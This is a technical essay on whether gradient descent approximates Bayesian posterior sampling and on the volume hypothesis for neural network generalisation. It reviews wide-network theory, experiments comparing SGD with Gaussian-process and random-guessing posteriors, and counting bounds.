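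Noise in the targets requires another change. If the target has noise of variance 1 and both weights start as standard normals, the posterior for the sum has mean 2/3 and variance 2/3, but gradient descent run to an exact fit always returns a sum of 1. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) corrects this by changing the loss for each run, a method it credits to Papandreou and Yuille (2010). The new loss uses targets with fresh random noise added and includes a penalty, scaled by the prior, on the distance from the random start. The minimiser of this loss is an exact posterior draw.

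Any algorithm that finds the minimum will work, because all the randomness is in the loss. The procedure therefore passes both tests from the start of this discussion, since each run minimises a loss and the solutions from repeated runs are exact samples from the posterior.

### Very wide networks

A neural network is not linear in its weights, but a very wide one can behave almost as if it were. Consider a network with one hidden layer of $n$ ReLU units,

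$$f(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{n}}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j\max(0,\, u_j^{\top}x),$$

in which every $a_j$ and every entry of $u_j$ starts as an independent standard normal. The output is a sum of $n$ independent random terms, so for large $n$ it is close to Gaussian. In the limit, the outputs at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, which makes the random function a Gaussian process. Its kernel $K(x,x')$ gives the covariance between the outputs at two inputs. Neal proved this for one hidden layer in 1994, and later work extended it to deeper networks and other architectures.

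For two inputs $x$ and $x'$ of length 1 at an angle of 60°, the outputs of this network each have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.609. If $x$ is the only training example, with target 1, the posterior for the output at $x'$ has mean 0.609 and variance $1 - 0.609^2 = 0.629$.

If we train only the last layer, the hidden units provide fixed features and the network is linear in the weights $a_j$, which start with equal variances. The exact case applies, and a run that starts with the function $f_0$ ends with

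$$f(x') = f_0(x') + \frac{K(x',x)}{K(x,x)}\big(1 - f_0(x)\big).$$

Across random starts, the trained network's output has the mean and variance of the posterior. Mingard's Oxford thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), describes the result of last-layer training as the posterior mean and not a sample. That is true if the network's output starts at zero, since the formula then gives 0.609 every time, but from random starts each run gives a different draw.

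Training all the layers breaks the match. Lee, Xiao and colleagues showed in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) that an infinitely wide network follows its first-order Taylor expansion around the starting weights, which is a linear model. The features of this model are the derivatives of the output with respect to every weight. Multiplying the derivatives at two inputs and summing the products over all weights gives the neural tangent kernel, $\Theta(x,x')$. In the example, $\Theta$ is 2 for an input with itself and 0.942 for the pair.

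Training all layers gives the same formula with $\Theta$ in place of $K$, so the coefficient of the starting error is $0.942/2 = 0.471$. But the starting function still has covariance $K$. This mismatch is similar to the one in the model with unequal variances, and the resulting distribution over functions is not a posterior for either kernel.

| Distribution of the output at the new input | Mean | Variance |
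|---|---|---|
| Posterior with the random network as prior | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Last layer trained from random starts | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| All layers trained from random starts | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Posterior with $\Theta$ as the prior covariance | 0.47 | 1.56 |

Lee and colleagues show that the predictions of trained wide networks follow a Gaussian process, which is a weaker claim than that they follow a posterior. Mingard and colleagues write that linearisation proves that gradient descent samples from the posterior in this regime. By the calculation above, this is true when only the last layer is trained, but not when the whole network is trained in the ordinary way.

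Adding an untrained random function to each network can repair the mismatch. If the function's covariance is $\Theta - K$, the starting outputs have covariance $\Theta$, and each run gives a draw from the posterior in the last row. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) develops a correction of this kind. But ordinary training includes no such function, and the corrected prior is no longer the distribution of functions that randomly initialised networks compute.

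In the table, ordinary training differs moderately from the posterior, so it might still be an approximate sampler. The theory is exact only at infinite width. Lee and colleagues also found excellent agreement between the predictions of networks of practical size and those of their linearised versions, but to learn how close either comes to a posterior, we would have to count functions.

### The parameter-function map

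The parameter-function map takes each setting of the weights to the function the network computes. Many settings give the same function, so random weights produce some functions far more often than others. The prior probability $P(f)$ is the chance that randomly drawn weights compute $f$.

A perceptron with two binary inputs returns 1 if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ is positive and 0 otherwise. It can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions of two bits. Suppose we draw the two weights and the bias uniformly between −1 and 1. A commenter on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, a forum post about this research, calculated that the function that always returns 1 has probability 13/48, "or" has 2/48, and "and" has 1/48. By symmetry, the function that always returns 0 also has probability 13/48, so the two constant functions make up more than half of the prior.

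Now suppose we train on three of the four inputs, $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, all with the label 0. Only two functions fit, the constant 0 and "and", and they differ only at $(1,1)$. The constant has 13 times the posterior probability of "and". Both functions fit the data equally well, so this preference comes entirely from the parameter-function map.

Mingard and colleagues argue that the map is similarly biased towards simple functions in large networks. They cite an upper bound from algorithmic information theory on a function's probability, which falls exponentially as the function's complexity increases. The bound implies that functions with high probability are simple, but a simple function can still have a low probability. In the forum discussion, one of the study's authors gave the identity function as an example and suggested that its low probability may be why networks struggle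 to learn it.

The relevant kind of simplicity is also uncertain. The bound concerns Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. No algorithm can calculate this in general, so the experiments use substitutes, such as the fraction of inputs that lie close to an input with a different label. A commenter objected that it is misleading to call the preference a bias towards low Kolmogorov complexity, because the substitutes detect only some ways of compressing a function. The author agreed that Kolmogorov complexity is not the best measure here.

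### Counting the functions that training finds

Mingard and colleagues compared two probabilities for each function $f$ that fits the training set $S$. The posterior probability $P_B(f \mid S)$ depends on the volume of weights that compute $f$. $P_{\mathrm{OPT}}(f \mid S)$, the fraction of training runs that end at $f$, depends on the volume of starting weights from which training reaches $f$. If the two differed greatly, the optimiser would have to be an important source of the preference for functions that generalise.

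To estimate the second probability, the researchers counted how often each function appeared over many training runs. The main network had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units each and was trained on 10,000 MNIST images to tell odd digits from even ones. They drew the starting weights from a truncated Gaussian and discarded runs that never fitted the whole training set. They recorded the labels that each trained network gave to 100 test images. Two networks counted as the same function if they agreed on all 100 labels, so there were $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible functions.

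Drawing random weights until a network fits 10,000 images would take far too long, so they estimated the posterior from the Gaussian process of an infinitely wide network. For squared loss, they treated the labels as numerical targets with a noise variance of 0.002, sampled outputs for the test images from the exact posterior of the Gaussian process, and took the sign of each output as the predicted label. For cross-entropy loss, they used the 0–1 likelihood. Its posterior has no exact formula, so they approximated it with expectation propagation, a standard method.

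For the main network, trained with SGD on squared loss, Mingard and colleagues took a million samples from SGD and a million from the posterior. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability in both sets, and the two probabilities for each of these functions typically agreed within a factor of ten. The 913 functions found by both methods made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. A single function with one test error accounted for about half of each set.

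The agreement also held for other networks and datasets. The table gives average test errors for squared loss. The IMDb task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the LSTM is a recurrent network for sequences. The ionosphere data are radar measurements with 34 features.

| Network and data | Optimiser | Trained networks | Posterior samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | SGD | 1.88% | 1.61% |
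| Fully connected, MNIST | Adagrad, 64 extra epochs | 1.53% | 1.61% |
| Convolutional with pooling, Fashion-MNIST | SGD | 2.01% | 2.00% |
| LSTM, IMDb | Adadelta | 5.22% | 5.04% |
| Fully connected, ionosphere | Adam | 4.59% | 5.41% |
| Fully connected, MNIST with 20% random labels | SGD | 13.4% | 5.80% |

For the convolutional network, SGD and the Gaussian process both returned the same function more than 99% of the time. The LSTM result is less clear, because the functions that both methods found made up only 77% of the training runs and 54% of the posterior samples. With only 2,200 runs, one method or the other would miss many functions by chance.

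SGD clearly failed to match the posterior in the last row, where the researchers randomised a fifth of the training labels. It still found nearly all the functions with high posterior probability, but only 24% of its runs ended on one of them. The rest produced functions that never appeared among the posterior samples, and the average error was more than twice as high. Small training sets had a similar effect. With 1,000 MNIST images instead of 10,000, only about 40% of Adagrad's runs produced functions that the Gaussian process also found.

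Mingard and colleagues' explanation for the agreement also predicts these failures. If a function takes up a large volume of weight space, training should usually reach it from a large volume of starting points. When the volumes of different functions differ by many orders of magnitude, an optimiser would need a very strong bias to change which functions it finds most often. With random labels, the posterior spreads over a huge number of functions with more similar probabilities, so smaller biases can change the outcome. The sampling claim is therefore an approximation that is most accurate when the prior strongly favours a few of the functions that fit, rather than a general property of SGD.

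They compare the mechanism to evolution, where a population often reaches common structures first because many genotypes produce them. This argument applies even if the weights don't reach a stationary distribution, and in most of these experiments they couldn't have reached one, because training stopped at the first epoch without errors.

### Differences between optimisers

The posterior depends on the network and the data but not on the optimiser, so it cannot explain differences between optimisers. The researchers trained the fully connected network on MNIST with cross-entropy loss and several optimisers.

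| Optimiser | Batch size | Average test error |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 32 | 1.13% |
| Adam | 128 | 2.20% |
| Adam | 512 | 2.67% |
| Adam, four times the learning rate | 512 | 2.14% |
| Adagrad | 128 | 2.63% |
| Adadelta | 128 | 1.23% |
| RMSprop | 128 | 1.02% |

In every case, the functions' frequencies correlated well with their posterior probabilities, but the optimisers differed in how strongly they favoured the most likely functions. At a batch size of 128, Adam and Adagrad produced similar distributions, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably from each other. Adam with a batch size of 32 resembled RMSprop with a batch size of 128. For squared loss, the effect of batch size was reversed, with larger batches giving lower error. Training Adam for 64 epochs after it first reached zero training error lowered its test error from 2.20% to 1.73% and brought the frequencies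 closer to the posterior.

Mingard and colleagues call these effects second-order. That is reasonable if the question is why networks generalise at all, since guessing would give a 50% error and every optimiser in the table is below 3%. They treat improving a network that already generalises as a separate question. The optimiser matters a great deal for that question, because the worst setting in the table makes 2.6 times as many errors as the best.

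### Objections and replies

Comparing functions only by their labels on 100 test images ignores any differences elsewhere. Mingard and colleagues accept this limitation so that they can count how often each function appears. On a larger test set, hardly any function would appear twice, and doubling the number of images roughly squares the number of runs needed. They repeated one comparison with a different set of 100 images and got similar results.

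One of their own findings strengthens the objection. The networks misclassified different images almost independently, so multiplying the error probabilities of individual images gave accurate probabilities for whole functions. The distribution over $10^{30}$ functions therefore reduces to about 100 error probabilities, most of them close to zero. If a network almost always classifies 95 images correctly but often misclassifies the other five, 32 functions carry nearly all the probability. SGD and the Gaussian process will assign similar probabilities to those 32 functions if they have similar error probabilities on the five difficult images.

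A critic in the forum discussion found such agreement unsurprising, because the test images came from the same distribution that both methods had learned to fit. One of the study's authors replied that it is unsurprising only if one already assumes that SGD has little effect on which function is chosen. The reply is partly convincing, because an optimiser with strong biases of its own could have made different mistakes. But similar methods may also misclassify the same images for reasons unrelated to sampling. The test is good evidence that the prior can account for low error on these tasks, but weaker evidence that SGD reproduces the posterior in detail.

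The posterior itself is an estimate. For squared loss, the main approximation is to treat a network of width 1,024 as infinitely wide, which earlier work had found accurate for the prior. For cross-entropy loss, the estimate relies on expectation propagation, which is less reliable. It tended to underestimate posterior probabilities on small Boolean problems, where direct sampling was feasible. Mingard and colleagues therefore multiplied the cross-entropy estimates by a constant to make them add up to one. The constant was 3.59 for the fully connected network on MNIST, but 97 for the ionosphere data and 115,000 for the LSTM. Multiplying by a constant doesn't change the ratios between functions' probabilities, so these comparisons can support the claim that SGD's probabilities correlate with the posterior's, but not that they are equal. The squared-loss results are stronger evidence because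 they don't need the constant.

The neural tangent kernel matched SGD less closely than the Gaussian process posterior did. This is surprising because the tangent kernel describes gradient descent itself, on an infinitely wide network with very small steps. Its average error was similar, at 1.69%, but the functions it found covered only 66% of SGD's runs. Two low-error functions each had a probability of around 5% under SGD but less than about 0.001% under the tangent kernel. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the very small steps may be responsible. Whatever the cause, the exact theory of wide networks does not explain why SGD came so close to the posterior in these experiments.

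The tasks were also small, with two classes and at most 45,000 training examples. The author who replied in the forum argued that the architecture should be the default explanation for larger tasks too, partly because bounds that depend only on the architecture predict the performance of much larger networks well. But the author accepted that the method would need major changes to test narrow networks and very large models. Another participant, who had applied Gaussian processes to state-of-the-art architectures, thought the problems in the study were not quite large enough to settle the matter.

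### Whether learned features matter

The longest argument in the forum was about feature learning, the changes that training makes to the hidden layers. An infinitely wide network under the usual scaling can fit its data with almost no change to those layers. The critic argued that SGD on an ordinary network may develop a unit that detects cars, while the Gaussian process has to approximate such a detector with an enormous combination of random features. The two could fit the same images and generalise differently. The critic also cited work by Greg Yang, in which networks trained by SGD learn features even at infinite width if the weights are scaled differently. Random sampling at infinite width does not learn features, so the two procedures differ under that scaling.

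The study's author replied that random sampling gives the same posterior over functions whether one samples all the layers or freezes random hidden layers and samples only the last. On this view, feature learning helps a narrow network fit the data, but does not improve the choice among functions that fit.

The reply depends on how we sample. Suppose that two sets of random features are equally common, and that a random last layer fits the data once in 10 tries with the first set and once in 1,000 tries with the second. If we redraw the whole network after every failure, the first set appears among the successful networks 100 times as often as the second. If we freeze the features and redraw only the last layer until it fits, both sets appear equally often. Only the first procedure samples from the posterior, so posterior sampling does select features, in proportion to how often a random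 last layer fits the data with them. The distinction disappears at infinite width, where all random sets of features are effectively the same, but it could matter in the narrow networks that the argument was about.

Mingard's thesis also contains evidence that features matter for more than fitting the training data. It describes a five-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST with either all layers or only the last layer free. With frozen random features, the last layer needed a width of about 1,000 to fit the training set, and test accuracy was 95%. With all layers free, a width of 20 was enough, and test accuracy was near 100%. Mingard concludes that feature learning helped generalisation here even when the random features were sufficient to fit the data.

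### Later tests on other networks

The thesis also reports unpublished experiments that test how far the original study's result extends. Mingard summarises the earlier results as a power law in which $P_{\mathrm{OPT}}(f \mid S)$ is roughly proportional to $P_B(f \mid S)^a$, where $a$ is about 1 and usually not below it. When $a$ is above 1, the optimiser favours the most probable functions even more than the posterior does. At $a = 1.2$, for example, a function with 100 times the posterior probability of another would turn up about 250 times as often.

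Networks with large starting weights depart from the posterior more fundamentally. Mingard trained five-layer tanh networks on MNIST with Adam, varying the scale of the starting weights. At the smallest scale, trained networks and posterior samples had similar errors. At a scale five times larger, the average posterior sample had an error of 41%, while the trained networks had an error of 9.8%. A majority vote over many posterior samples would have had an error of about 10%. Training therefore came close to the posterior mean, as one would want from an optimiser, rather than to a typical draw.

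The two-weight model shows why single draws get worse as the starting weights get larger. With starting weights of standard deviation 1, the prediction for $(1,0)$ is positive in 76% of draws. With a standard deviation of 5, it is positive in only 56%, although the mean prediction is still 0.5. Gradient descent keeps the same random spread here, so it does no better than the posterior. The tanh networks evidently lose most of the spread during training. Mingard attributes this to gradient descent changing the directions with large eigenvalues fastest, which makes the signal grow relative to the noise from the starting weights.

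Convolutional networks trained on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 had similar overall accuracy to posterior samples, but the frequencies of individual functions in the two groups correlated less well than in the earlier experiments. Part of the difference came from individual images, including two that the Gaussian process misclassified about 75% of the time and the trained networks only about 5% of the time.

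Mingard attributes the disagreement to features that the optimiser learns and the prior does not contain. The comparison can't fully establish this, because the Gaussian process represents an infinitely wide network and the trained network is finite. The finite network's posterior could differ from the Gaussian process, so some of the disagreement could come from the approximation rather than from SGD. Separating the two requires samples from the finite network's posterior.

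## Random guessing in place of gradient descent

Mingard and colleagues had to estimate the posterior from infinitely wide networks, but on very small problems one can sample the posterior of a finite network exactly by guessing. Chiang and colleagues named this procedure Guess and Check in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023). It draws all the weights at random, checks whether the network labels every training example correctly, and draws again if it doesn't. Guess and Check uses no gradients and accepts every network that fits, so if the accepted networks generalise well, the reason must lie in the architecture, the distribution of the random weights and the data.

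The volume hypothesis is that weights that generalise well make up most of the prior probability (the "volume") of the weights that fit the training data. It therefore predicts that weights guessed at random from the prior will usually generalise well if they fit the training data.

### Accepted guesses are posterior draws

Let $q$ be the prior probability that a random draw fits the training data, and let $w$ be a setting of the weights that fits. The probability that the first $t-1$ draws fail and draw $t$ gives $w$ is $(1-q)^{t-1}p(w)$. Summing over all $t$ gives

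$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-q)^{t-1}\,p(w) = \frac{p(w)}{q}.$$

The accepted guesses follow the prior restricted to the weights that fit and rescaled to sum to one, which is the posterior under the 0–1 likelihood. Statisticians call this method rejection sampling. It doesn't require small steps, Gaussian noise or long runs, so it passes the sampling test by construction.

For example, only two functions fit the three training examples of the earlier perceptron with two binary inputs: the constant function 0 and the function "and". Their prior probabilities are 13/48 and 1/48, so Guess and Check needs $48/14$, or about 3.4, draws on average and returns the constant function in 93% of cases.

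Whether that is good generalisation depends on the true label of the remaining input, $(1,1)$. If it is 0, 93% of the fitting volume generalises perfectly, but if it is 1, only 7% does, with the same network, prior and training data. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) make this point in general terms in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. They regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of a bias towards simple functions, because that bias is a property of the network, whereas generalising well also depends on the target.

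Guessing takes an enormous amount of computation. A function that labels inputs in two classes by coin flips fits 32 examples with probability $2^{-32}$, about one in four billion. The probability can be higher or lower for real networks with randomly guessed weights, but direct tests of Guess and Check have been limited to a few dozen examples.

### Simple functions and random weights

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) examined which functions networks with random weights compute. They evaluated small two-input networks on a grid of points and measured the complexity of each function in three ways. The first broke the function down into waves and took their average frequency, and the second broke it down into polynomials and took their average order. The third was how well a standard algorithm could compress the list of outputs. The three measures agreed closely.

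Almost all the random ReLU networks computed simple functions, at every depth and weight scale in the experiment. Such networks can represent complex functions, but only with precisely adjusted weights that random draws are unlikely to produce. Width made no difference. But with tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low for every activation.

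The preference for simple functions therefore comes from particular components. Teney and colleagues also built a network without this preference. With random weights, its outputs contain all frequencies at equal strength and look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but they found it practically useless. They report that Chiang and colleagues' results hold with a different loss function but not with this network.

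A simple function is also not always the right one. In another experiment, networks classified lists of integers by their sum in modular arithmetic, in three versions of the task whose labels alternated increasingly fast. A ReLU network could fit the training data perfectly in all three versions, but generalised only in the one with the slowest alternation. Some networks with other activations generalised in all three after the researchers tuned the scale of the inputs to the activations. These results support the volume hypothesis for ReLU networks on tasks with simple answers, but are evidence against it as a general law about neural networks.

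### A bound from counting

A short argument turns a preference for the target function into a guarantee. Suppose that random weights compute the target with probability $p$, and call a function bad if its error rate on new data is at least $\epsilon$. A bad function labels $N$ independent training examples correctly with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^N$. Averaged over training sets, bad functions that fit therefore make up at most $(1-\epsilon)^N$ of the prior. The target always fits, so all the fitting functions together make up at least $p$. An accepted guess is therefore bad with probability

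$$P(\text{bad}) \le \frac{(1-\epsilon)^N}{p}.$$

If $p = 2^{-100}$ and there are 1,000 examples, the right-hand side is about 4% at $\epsilon = 0.07$. The error is therefore below 7% with at least 95% confidence over the choice of both training set and guess. This result describes the volume of the good weights, but guessing is not a practical way to train because finding such a network could take around $10^{30}$ guesses.

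*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar bound with slightly larger constants, which gives 8.0% in the same example. The proof treats Guess and Check as choosing from a list of about $1/p$ functions drawn before anyone sees the data. The paper also shows that the fraction of fitting volume with high error shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. In the example, with probability very close to one, less than a billionth of the fitting volume has an error of 20% or more.

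The number of weights doesn't appear in the bound, so the bound can still be useful for a large network if $p$ is not too small. Buzaglo and colleagues obtain a lower limit on $p$ by assuming that a narrow "teacher" network computes the target and that each weight of a wider "student" takes one of $Q$ values, including zero, with equal probability. The student computes the same function as the teacher if some of its hidden units match the teacher's and the outgoing weights of all the others are zero. The incoming weights of those other units can take any value, which gives the simple function so much volume.

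For example, a teacher might have 10 inputs and 3 hidden units, and a student 100 hidden units, with one output, no biases and $Q = 4$. The student copies the teacher if 30 incoming and 100 outgoing weights have the right values, so $p$ is at least $4^{-130} = 2^{-260}$. For an error below 10% with 95% confidence, the bound above requires about 1,740 examples, while a classical bound that counts all $4^{1100}$ settings of the student's weights requires about 14,500. Each extra hidden unit adds 11 weights to the student but divides the lower bound on $p$ by only four.

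In deeper networks, the student has to cut every connection from surplus units to copied ones, so the number of weights that must be right grows with the product of the teacher's and the student's widths. If each unit has its own scaling factor, as with some normalisation methods, setting that factor to zero switches off a surplus unit. This number then falls to roughly the size of the teacher plus twice the number of units in the student.

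The guarantee assumes that the teacher labels all data correctly, that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, and that the accepted network fits every example, although Buzaglo and colleagues can relax this last condition. For continuous weights, they prove a similar result only for two-layer networks, with an assumption about the margin. The strongest assumption is that a small teacher exists. Sterkenburg and colleagues found that simplicity arguments lacked this kind of assumption about data, and the theorem does not show that photographs or film reviews satisfy it.

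The guarantee also isn't unique to sampling. Buzaglo and colleagues note that a rule that always picks the function with the highest prior probability among those that fit the data needs about the same number of examples. A sampler and an optimiser can therefore both benefit from the same bias in the parameter-function map.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extend the theorem to deep ReLU networks with continuous weights. Exact copies of the teacher then have zero volume, so they count students whose weights lie close enough to a copy to give nearly the same predictions. For a teacher of width $w$ and depth $d$ and a student of width $W$ and depth $D$, the error rate after $N$ examples is at most of order

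$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{N},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where an error is a prediction that misses the target by more than a fixed tolerance. With a teacher of width 5 and depth 3 and a student of width 1,000 and depth 10, the numerator is 150,000, while the student has about 10 million weights.

Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to alter some of the training labels. The proof adds a small component to the teacher that memorises the altered labels as narrow spikes, which leave most other predictions unchanged. If the adversary alters a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels, the bound on the error is roughly $W\epsilon$, where $W$ is the network's width. For a network of width 100 with 1% of the training labels altered, the bound is about 1, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. The theorem shows that a random fit can tolerate some noise, but not that a wide network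 can tolerate a realistic amount.

### Tests on a few dozen examples

None of these bounds involves SGD, so they don't show whether it does better than guessing. Chiang and colleagues compared the two on small two-class image tasks. They drew both the guessed weights and SGD's starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1. They then grouped the fitted networks by a normalised training loss, which removes the effect of scaling up the weights. Within a group, guessed networks had about the same test accuracy as trained ones. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the architecture is mainly responsible for generalisation and that SGD's bias towards certain solutions is secondary.

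Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced the agreement to the starting weights. They used each method to fit 2,000 copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, to 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. With Chiang and colleagues' starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and guessing averaged 82.8%. With the smaller starting weights that practitioners normally use, SGD reached 96.3%. The accuracy of guessing did not change, because rescaling a layer of this ReLU network does not affect which class it chooses.

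Large starting weights hinder SGD because they produce large outputs. Once such a network classifies every training image correctly, its cross-entropy loss is already small and its gradients are tiny, so training almost stops while the decision boundary is still close to some training images. With smaller starting weights, SGD keeps widening the margin.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks they had found by guessing that already fitted the training data perfectly. Further training improved test accuracy in almost all cases. This is strong evidence against the volume hypothesis in this setting, because SGD moved from typical fits to better ones that random draws rarely find. It also suggests that agreement between SGD and the posterior depends on when training stops, and Mingard and colleagues stopped most of their runs as soon as the network classified every training example correctly.

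In further tests with up to 32 training images from MNIST and 24 from CIFAR-10, Peleg and Hein varied the size of the networks. Wider networks did better when trained with SGD, but guessing gave much the same accuracy at every width, and the probability that a guess fitted the data hardly changed. Chiang and colleagues had reported that guessing improves with width. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the normalised loss, which isn't comparable between networks of different widths, and a different normalisation reversed the trend. Deeper networks did worse with guessing and the same or worse with SGD, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful with more data.

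### Measuring volume with more examples

A few dozen images may be too few for a fair test, since many functions fit them but generalise poorly. Using more images requires a way to measure volumes that doesn't rely on randomly guessing weights that fit. The Wang–Landau algorithm, from physics, can do this. It estimates how many states of a system have each energy. Here the states are settings of the weights, and accuracy or loss replaces energy.

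Pakman and colleagues describe the procedure for networks whose weights are all −1 or 1. Let $g(A,Q)$ be the number of weight settings with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$. The algorithm starts with the same estimate of $g$ everywhere and repeatedly proposes flipping a few weights. It accepts a move from $(A,Q)$ to $(A',Q')$ with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{g(A,Q)}{g(A',Q')}\right),$$

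and then multiplies the estimate at its current position by a factor greater than one. Common combinations of accuracies soon get high estimates, which pushes the walk towards rare ones. When the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, the algorithm reduces the factor and continues, until the estimates settle. The final values of $g$ show which test accuracy is most common among the networks that fit all the training data.

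An early application of this method, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), supported the volume hypothesis using a small fully connected network on points arranged in spirals. At zero training error or very low training loss, the states with the largest volume had very high test accuracy, and this accuracy increased with the network's depth. Yang and colleagues (2026), in *High-Entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, combined a variant of the method with techniques from molecular dynamics, the simulation of moving particles, and applied it to larger datasets than guessing can handle. According to Pakman and colleagues' summary of the results, in many models the volume at low training loss peaked at a test performance similar to or better than that of carefully tuned SGD. In one example, the advantage disappeared when the network was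 wide enough.

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict with Peleg and Hein. They measured volumes for three convolutional networks with 76,000 to 152,000 binary weights, trained on 30, 300 or 600 images in ten classes. Each table cell gives the most common test accuracy among random networks that fit the data, followed by the average accuracy after full-batch gradient learning.

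| Data and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5% / 58.7% | 66.6% / 83.2% | 75.0% / 88.5% |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5% / 55.2% | 70.5% / 78.8% | 72.9% / 85.5% |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9% / 59.5% | 68.7% / 84.1% | 77.1% / 89.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7% / 58.8% | 62.1% / 76.5% | 67.3% / 76.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4% / 53.6% | 61.5% / 72.8% | 65.6% / 71.0% |
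| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4% / 61.2% | 62.0% / 77.5% | 68.1% / 79.6% |

In every row, the gap is smaller at 600 images than at 30. For the base network on MNIST, it falls from 30.2 percentage points to 13.5. Minibatch training gives the same overall pattern, with gaps of 17 to 27 points at 30 images and 7 to 12 points at 600. In 4 of the 12 comparisons, however, the gap grows between 300 and 600 images.

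Pakman and colleagues conclude that the biases of gradient descent matter most when data are scarce and the volume of good solutions matters more as data accumulate. This fits both earlier results and the close agreement that Mingard and colleagues found with 10,000 images, although they approximated the posterior.

The trend differs when we compare errors instead of accuracies. On MNIST, the base network's typical random fit made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient learning with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. The ratio also rose for the other two networks on MNIST, but fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. The gap in percentage points must narrow somewhat as both accuracies approach 100%. These experiments therefore show that random fits improve greatly with more data, but not that they catch up with gradient learning.

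The networks measured are also unusual in having binary weights, which gradient learning needs a special procedure to train. Pakman and colleagues combined this procedure with the Adam optimiser, so their "SGD" is not the plain method. The largest run took 645 hours, which makes the trend hard to extend. In most of their comparisons, wider networks had better random fits, unlike in Peleg and Hein's results. Pakman and colleagues attribute such differences to the choice of networks and datasets.

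### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

Matrix factorisation is simple enough that one can prove theorems about width and depth. Alexander and colleagues compare random guessing with gradient descent as ways to recover a low-rank matrix from too few measurements.

Suppose we know three entries of a two-by-two matrix, 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 at the lower left. If the matrix has rank one, the missing entry must be 6. When the matrix is written as a product of factors, gradient descent from small weights tends towards low rank, and so towards this answer. Guess and Check draws the factors at random until the three known entries are about right. If the factors are very wide, each entry of their product is a sum of many small random terms, and the four entries become independent Gaussian numbers. The three known entries then carry no information about the fourth, which keeps its prior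 distribution, centred on zero.

Alexander and colleagues prove this in general. As the width $k$ grows, the probability that an accepted guess has low error on unmeasured parts of the matrix converges to that of a random draw that ignores the data. For Gaussian weights, the difference shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{k}$. The theorem covers linear, tanh and other activations whose output changes sign when the input does, but not ReLU. For two linear layers, an earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent from small random weights approximately recovers the matrix, under conditions on the measurements. Alexander and colleagues say this is the first proven case in which guessing does worse than gradient descent.

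Depth has the opposite effect. Multiplying many random matrices stretches some directions far more than others. If each of ten factors stretches one direction 1.5 times as much as another, the product stretches it 58 times as much. Very deep products are therefore close to rank one, and a guess that matches 1, 2 and 3 must have a last entry close to 6. Alexander and colleagues prove that the probability of a poor accepted guess falls in proportion to $1/d$ as the depth $d$ grows. The proof requires linear layers, a true matrix of rank one and norm one, and a prior that rescales the product to norm one. Guessing succeeds here because the architecture mostly produces matrices close to rank one, and the true matrix has rank one.

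They confirmed both trends on five-by-five rank-one matrices with 15 measurements. Guessing was no better than chance at large widths, but its performance approached that of gradient descent as depth grew to ten layers. Gradient descent did well throughout with linear and tanh activations, but less well with leaky ReLU at two layers.

The width theorem assumes that the allowed training loss stays fixed as width grows, so guessing could still succeed with a stricter threshold at each width. The theorem also differs from Peleg and Hein's experiments, in which width did not affect guessing. This difference, together with Pakman and colleagues' results, makes it unlikely that width affects guessing the same way in every architecture.

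### A threshold for zero error

Another theorem concerns networks that fit the training data exactly. Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, prove that a random exact fit has no error at all on new data once the number of examples reaches

$$d - d_0 + 1,$$

where $d$ is the number of weights and $d_0$ is the dimension of the set of weights that compute the target function.

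The proof compares the dimensions of the sets of correct and wrong solutions. Each example adds an equation that the weights must satisfy, which normally lowers the dimension of the set of wrong solutions by one. The correct solutions satisfy every equation, so their dimension stays the same. Once the wrong solutions have the lower dimension, a random fit is correct with probability one. In the two-weight model that predicts $abx$, the weights that compute the target $x$ form the curve $ab = 1$, so $d = 2$, $d_0 = 1$ and the threshold is two examples. The theorem gives only an upper limit, and in this model one example is enough.

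For deep linear networks, Yoshida and colleagues derive a threshold of one more than the number of weights in the teacher, however large the student is. A deep linear network can compute only linear functions, and $m+1$ examples in general position determine a linear function of $m$ inputs with a constant term. For networks with non-linear activations, the threshold depends on the student's width as well as the teacher's.

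The theorem is consistent with the failure of guessing in wide matrix factorisations. For a five-by-five matrix and two factors of width 8 or more, fixing the product removes 25 dimensions, so the threshold is 26 measurements. That is one more than the number of entries in the matrix, and Alexander and colleagues used only 15.

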